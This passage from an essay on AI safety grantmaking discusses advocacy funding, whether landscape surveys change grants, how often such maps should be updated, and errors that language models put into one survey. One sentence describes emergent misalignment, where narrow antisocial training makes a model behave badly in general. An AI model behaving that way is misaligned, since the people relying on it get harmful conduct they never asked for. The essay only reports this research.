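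Another complaint is that funders neglect advocacy. In a series of forum posts in 2025, the former head of an AI policy group estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought this was backwards, since the field already had a dozen good policy ideas but nobody to draft them into laws and persuade Congress to pass them. On the teams that make AI safety grants, he counted four people with academic-style backgrounds for every advocate, and he suspected that the academic types felt more comfortable funding work like their own. He had a personal stake in the argument, because his group had needed money from these funders.

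He also objected that the funders didn't score applications against written criteria, as he had done when he helped counties choose homelessness projects. Under those criteria, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar rubrics, with the option to overrule a score if they explained why in writing. He sent a draft of his criticism to the five largest institutional funders, and their corrections didn't change his view that they judged most governance proposals informally.

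Grantmakers write down their reasoning for colleagues. 80,000 Hours says they need to set out their main uncertainties and the strength of their evidence so that colleagues can approve a grant or object to it. These documents are internal, so applicants can't use them to find out what a funder wants.

A rubric for AI policy would also be harder to write than one for housing. A funder could award points for meetings with officials or mentions in the press, but an advocacy group can get many of both without changing a law. Researchers would also have an incentive to publish papers that score well. Even so, I think published criteria are worth trying, because outsiders could at least argue about how much each criterion should count. The claim that advocacy needs more money has some independent support, since people at the 2026 summit on existential risk ranked advocacy and policy first among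 the fields that needed more resources.

More advocacy money could create a problem if it all goes to the same groups. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that wealthy AI company employees who want to influence Washington will find only a few safety organisations to fund, most of them committed to one strategy. His example is the draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would apply a version of the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI nationally in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development.

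Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and one of them ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks they are betting that public concern will bring a better deal later. They also depend on an alliance with unions, child safety groups and others who would never accept this trade. He considers the bet reasonable for any one organisation, but he doesn't want the whole field to make it. He worries that politicians who care about AI safety will avoid proposing compromises if they expect an advertising campaign against them.

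Leicht admits that he liked the draft, which makes him a less neutral judge of the groups that opposed it. A united coalition may also get better terms than several small ones that undercut each other. But his argument still matters for anyone using a map to allocate advocacy money, because a donor can't see from a table that shows $40 million for "policy" whether the money funds ten strategies or one.

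### Have published maps changed any decisions?

Grantmakers need the kind of information maps contain. Alex Lawsen, a grantmaker at Coefficient, has written that a strong grantmaker can track every related effort and notice gaps that persist. 80,000 Hours counts studying the AI safety landscape as good preparation for the job. But grantmakers can also learn this from applications, conversations and private information about grantees, much of which a public survey can't include.

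Muehlhauser, Mendel and 80,000 Hours do not credit any published survey with a particular grant. This is weak evidence that surveys have no effect, since all three were trying to attract grantmakers and had little reason to list what they read.

The most direct report of influence concerns careers. A commenter on Mendel's post uses Coefficient's technical RFP to prompt people who want to enter the field to think about which experiments they could run, or which skills they would need first. The 2025 shallow review treats such an RFP as a map, so this is some evidence that a map shapes career advice. But it is one comment, about a list that comes with funding, and the commenter doesn't say whether anyone changed jobs as a result.

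Coefficient picked 21 research topics to fund before IAPS had finished collecting answers to its expert survey. The ranking published from that survey is the best known, but it can't explain Coefficient's choice, even where the two lists agree. It could have influenced later grants.

Some people who map the field also help allocate money. Gavin Leech of the shallow review is one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who have surveyed the AI safety literature, were two of the three Fairness Track recommenders in 2025. They probably learned things from their surveys that affected their recommendations. Other grantmakers would get this benefit of mapmaking only if they read the surveys.

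Grantmaking also produces maps. Mowshowitz turned what he learned on the fund's panels into a public list of charities, with a website that donors can sort by mission, funding needed and his confidence in each one. Our donor could use it to find a dozen groups worth calling. She can infer little from a missing name, though, because he leaves out, without saying so, organisations he thinks are poor choices, along with some he never had time to consider and some that asked not to appear.

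Grant write-ups, application forms and founders' own accounts may contain better evidence. Until someone searches them for references to published surveys, whether maps affect grants remains unexamined. Coefficient could collect some evidence with little effort by asking every Tailwind applicant where the idea came from. It would also help to ask applicants who name a survey what they would have done without it, since they might soon have heard of the same gap from a friend.

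## How often should the map be redrawn, and can AI keep it current?

An out-of-date survey can do harm if it influences a grant. Suppose a founder finds an empty topic in last year's survey and asks for money to work on it, but two groups have started on it since. Someone will probably tell her before she hires anyone, but a donor reading the same survey at home may never find out. Updating costs money, so whoever publishes a map has to decide how out of date it can get before they revise it.

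### How fast each layer ages

Research agendas usually change over months. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a new agenda on emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow antisocial task makes it behave badly in general. It has 17 outputs from the year to 30 November 2025, and anyone still using the 2024 edition that November would have missed it. Agendas can also fade. The review lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, a way of splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. But it also lists a critical post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results and gave this kind of work lower priority. Papers take months to write, so a topic can lose researchers while its paper count is still high.

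An organisation can change much faster. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reported that PauseAI Global and PauseAI USA, which campaign for a halt to AI development, had recently split acrimoniously. A directory that still listed PauseAI as one organisation would have been wrong, and a donor using it might have funded the side she disagreed with.

Funders' open calls go out of date fastest. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China could help make AI safe. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, so a survey published each December would list the call only after the deadline. *Funding* (2026), a directory page last updated on 19 March, shows two Schmidt Sciences calls as open until 17 and 26 May, so both entries were out of date within ten weeks of the update.

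A funding call has a closing date, so a simple program can mark it as closed on that date. The program shouldn't delete the call, because the list of topics still shows what the funder wanted. Finding new calls is harder, and no program can predict when an organisation will split.

### Choosing an interval

Publishing more often costs more, and publishing less often leaves people with older information. Let c be the cost of a new edition and T the number of years between editions. Assume that each edition is accurate on the day it comes out, and that the yearly loss from its errors then grows at a constant rate d. When the map is t years old, it is costing its users dt a year through bad decisions. Over the life of one edition this adds up to dT²/2, or dT/2 a year on average. Adding the cost of publishing gives

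cost per year = c/T + dT/2

As T rises, the first term falls and the second grows. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + d/2, is zero, which gives T = √(2c/d).

Suppose an edition costs $100,000 and the yearly loss rises by $200,000 for each year the map ages (d = $200,000 per year squared). The best interval between editions is then one year. If d is nine times as large, the best interval is a third as long, or four months.

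| Time between editions | Cost per year if d = $200,000 | Cost per year if d = $1.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $333,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 year | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 years | $250,000 | $1,850,000 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured d. But errors in d matter fairly little, because the best publishing frequency depends on its square root. A publisher who guesses d four times too high will publish twice as often as necessary, which raises the total cost by only 25%.

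Part of d would be easy to measure. Someone could check 100 random entries from an old edition each month and record how many were still correct. Putting a dollar value on the errors is much harder. An outdated job title does readers almost no harm, but a donor who believes a fully funded group is short of money may waste her whole gift. To estimate the cost, a publisher would have to ask users which decisions they would have made differently with correct information.

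The model also suggests updating the layers separately, since d is much larger for open calls than for research agendas and a list of calls costs far less to revise than a whole survey. Arb Research estimated that the field was growing by around 20% a year and expected the list to become too big to compile by hand, even with help from language models. Growth affects the best interval less than one might expect, because a larger field raises both the cost of an edition and the harm from an old one. If c and d grow at the same rate, the best interval stays the same, but each edition costs more.

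### Editions, living documents and profiles

The shallow review comes out yearly, though one of its authors told a reader that the team was thinking of making it real-time and would discuss it "once we've recovered". A yearly edition lets the reviewers look at the whole field at once, so they can redesign the categories as well as add papers. In 2025 they added sections on better training data, written specifications for models, and approaches that start from many agents. With continuous updating, new papers would tend to go under old headings until somebody found time to rethink the headings. Readers can also compare one year's edition with another's, which they couldn't do if someone overwrote the page every week.

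Writers can correct their yearly lists for a while after publication. Mowshowitz apologised in advance for out-of-date information in his 2025 list of charities and promised to make corrections at least through the end of that year, so readers know how long they can rely on the list.

The funder bulletin's compiler plans to revise it regularly, and can change a single line when a funder announces something, without waiting for the next edition. The bulletin included a hiring deadline of 2 August and a grant deadline of 23 August, so parts of it go out of date quickly. But readers can't easily tell when each line was last checked.

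A date beside each figure would help readers adjust for what has changed since. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) was published on 26 November, but Chen wrote its questions in October. He said that his numbers were from mid-October and that Anthropic had gone public since. In early September, Stan had described the next wave of funding as waiting on the Anthropic and OpenAI listings, and less than three months later Anthropic had already listed.

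Some of the map can be updated without an editor. Manifund's *Trace* is a database of more than 4,500 AI safety grants, collected from public sources and going back to 2003. Programs revisit most of the sources regularly, and the site shows when they last did so. Automatic updating works for grants because a program can copy the fields of a funder's database without interpreting them. But *Trace* misses unpublished grants, and a list of past grants doesn't show whether a group still needs money.

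The people running the group are the ones who know that. In April 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database in which organisations and individual researchers would keep their own profiles up to date. The team fills in a first version from public sources. The organisation can then claim its profile and add what outsiders can't see, such as how long its money will last, how much it is trying to raise and which other funders it has applied to. A donor with $500,000 needs this information, and none of the published surveys contains it.

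A group has good reason to keep its profile current while it is raising money, but once it has the money it gains little from telling donors to look elsewhere. Applicants to the site's first grant round had to report money from other sources, but only while the round lasted. Groups also describe themselves favourably, so the site has experienced reviewers publish their top picks with reasons and lets other users comment or endorse.

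Those signals may be less independent than they look. A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* ("x-risk" means existential risk) warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on well-known names. He suggested collecting people's opinions privately before they read the discussion, then seeing how they changed. The team replied that it had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. Reviewers may therefore agree because they influenced one another, just as experts in a survey may agree because they have all read the same memos.

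### The million-dollar test

The team opened the round on 29 June 2026 to test the platform. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, successful applicants would get $5,000 to $50,000 each, with decisions due by 28 July. The team reserved $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, which rewards reviewing and may reveal new grantmakers. The other $900,000 would fund 18 to 180 grants. If the round went well, the team hoped to distribute about $1 million a month.

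No summary of the results seems to have been published, although the plan in April was to make every application, review and decision public. Individual project pages may show who got money, but outsiders can't judge whether the test worked without a summary that gives the number of applications, how long each decision took and the reasons for it.

The round offers one easy way to check whether self-maintained profiles stay current. Grantees agreed to post brief public updates every quarter, so the first ones should have appeared by about the end of October. Counting them would take an afternoon. But grantees promised these updates in return for money, so their record would probably be better than that of other groups on the site.

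### Invented titles and a placeholder link

Language models make updating more attractive because they lower c, the cost of an edition. In the invented example, the lowest possible total cost is √(2cd), or $200,000 a year. If models cut c from $100,000 to $25,000, the best interval between editions falls from a year to six months, and the total cost falls to $100,000 a year. The saving disappears if the models also introduce errors that cost readers $100,000 a year.

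The 2025 shallow review contained such errors. Its entry on AE Studio, which looks for overlooked alignment methods, gave three outputs plausible but invented titles, although the links led to real work. The one critique it listed was also invented, and its web address was a placeholder containing the word "example". Someone from AE Studio reported the errors in the comments and supplied the real titles. Arb Research's own checks and its outside reviewers had missed them.

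By July 2026 the reviewers had replaced the titles and left the space for critiques blank, but other mistakes remained. One paper on inoculation prompting has Nevan Wichers as its first author in one entry and Said Boulite in the entry on synthetic data. The synthetic data entry names eight people to contact, including Wichers, but lists none of them as an author on any of its eight outputs, so it probably has the wrong authors for several more papers. The red-teaming entry includes the auditing tool Petri twice and counts a funder's list of research topics as an output. A person could have made some of these mistakes as easily as a model.

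Ordinary software could have caught most of these errors. A program can open every link and compare the title on the page with the title in the survey, which would have exposed the three invented titles and the dead placeholder. It can also copy author names from the publisher's record instead of having a model write them, and flag any paper that appears twice in an entry or has different authors in different places. These checks take almost no effort to repeat for each new edition.

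Software can't tell whether a summary is fair or a critique is relevant, so a person still has to check some entries against their sources. Asking a second language model is a weaker check, because it may misread a passage in the same way as the first. Sending each entry to the people named in it works well for catching factual mistakes, as the AE Studio case shows, but they are unlikely to complain about too much praise.

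Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Arb Research used a model to filter its candidate links and left out roughly 2,500. A person could read a random sample of 100 rejected links in about a day. If three belonged in the review, the best estimate would be 75 wrongly rejected links in total, with a 95% range of about 15 to 213. That estimate is imprecise, but it would show whether the filter was wrongly rejecting a handful of papers or a large part of the field. The sample would not reveal papers the search never collected.

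The grantmaking.ai team hopes that every organisation will eventually have an AI assistant that keeps its profile current. Such assistants could make stale information harder to recognise, since they can rewrite a page every day without any new information. A profile should therefore show when a person last confirmed each important fact, separately from when the text last changed.

### Who pays for the upkeep

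Longterm Wiki, a public reference site that summarises sources and rates their importance, has an entry for a page it labels as Open Philanthropy's AI grant database. According to the summary below the label, the title is misleading and the page is actually a list of Coefficient Giving's funds. Neither mentions that Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving. An editor could fix the entry quickly, but nobody seems to have maintained the site since May 2026.

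Databases often end this way. A funder can announce a launch and a founder can point to it as the result of the grant, but neither gets credit for correcting 40 broken links. Each funder that uses a map also has a reason to hope another will pay for it. Yet an upkeep budget of $100,000 a year would be less than 0.01% of the $1.8 billion that the main charitable funders expected to give in 2026.

A funder could include the map's upkeep in the original grant. For example, it could pay 60% at launch and the rest over two years, with each later payment depending on the accuracy of 50 randomly chosen entries. Paying for the number of updates instead would reward trivial edits. Several funders could also share the cost.

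In the model, the loss from an old map grows forever, but in practice readers gradually stop using a site that is obviously out of date. A neglected site that still looks current is more dangerous, particularly if search engines and language models keep sending people to it. Maintainers who run out of money can put the date of the last check at the top of every page and mark the site as an archive before they leave.
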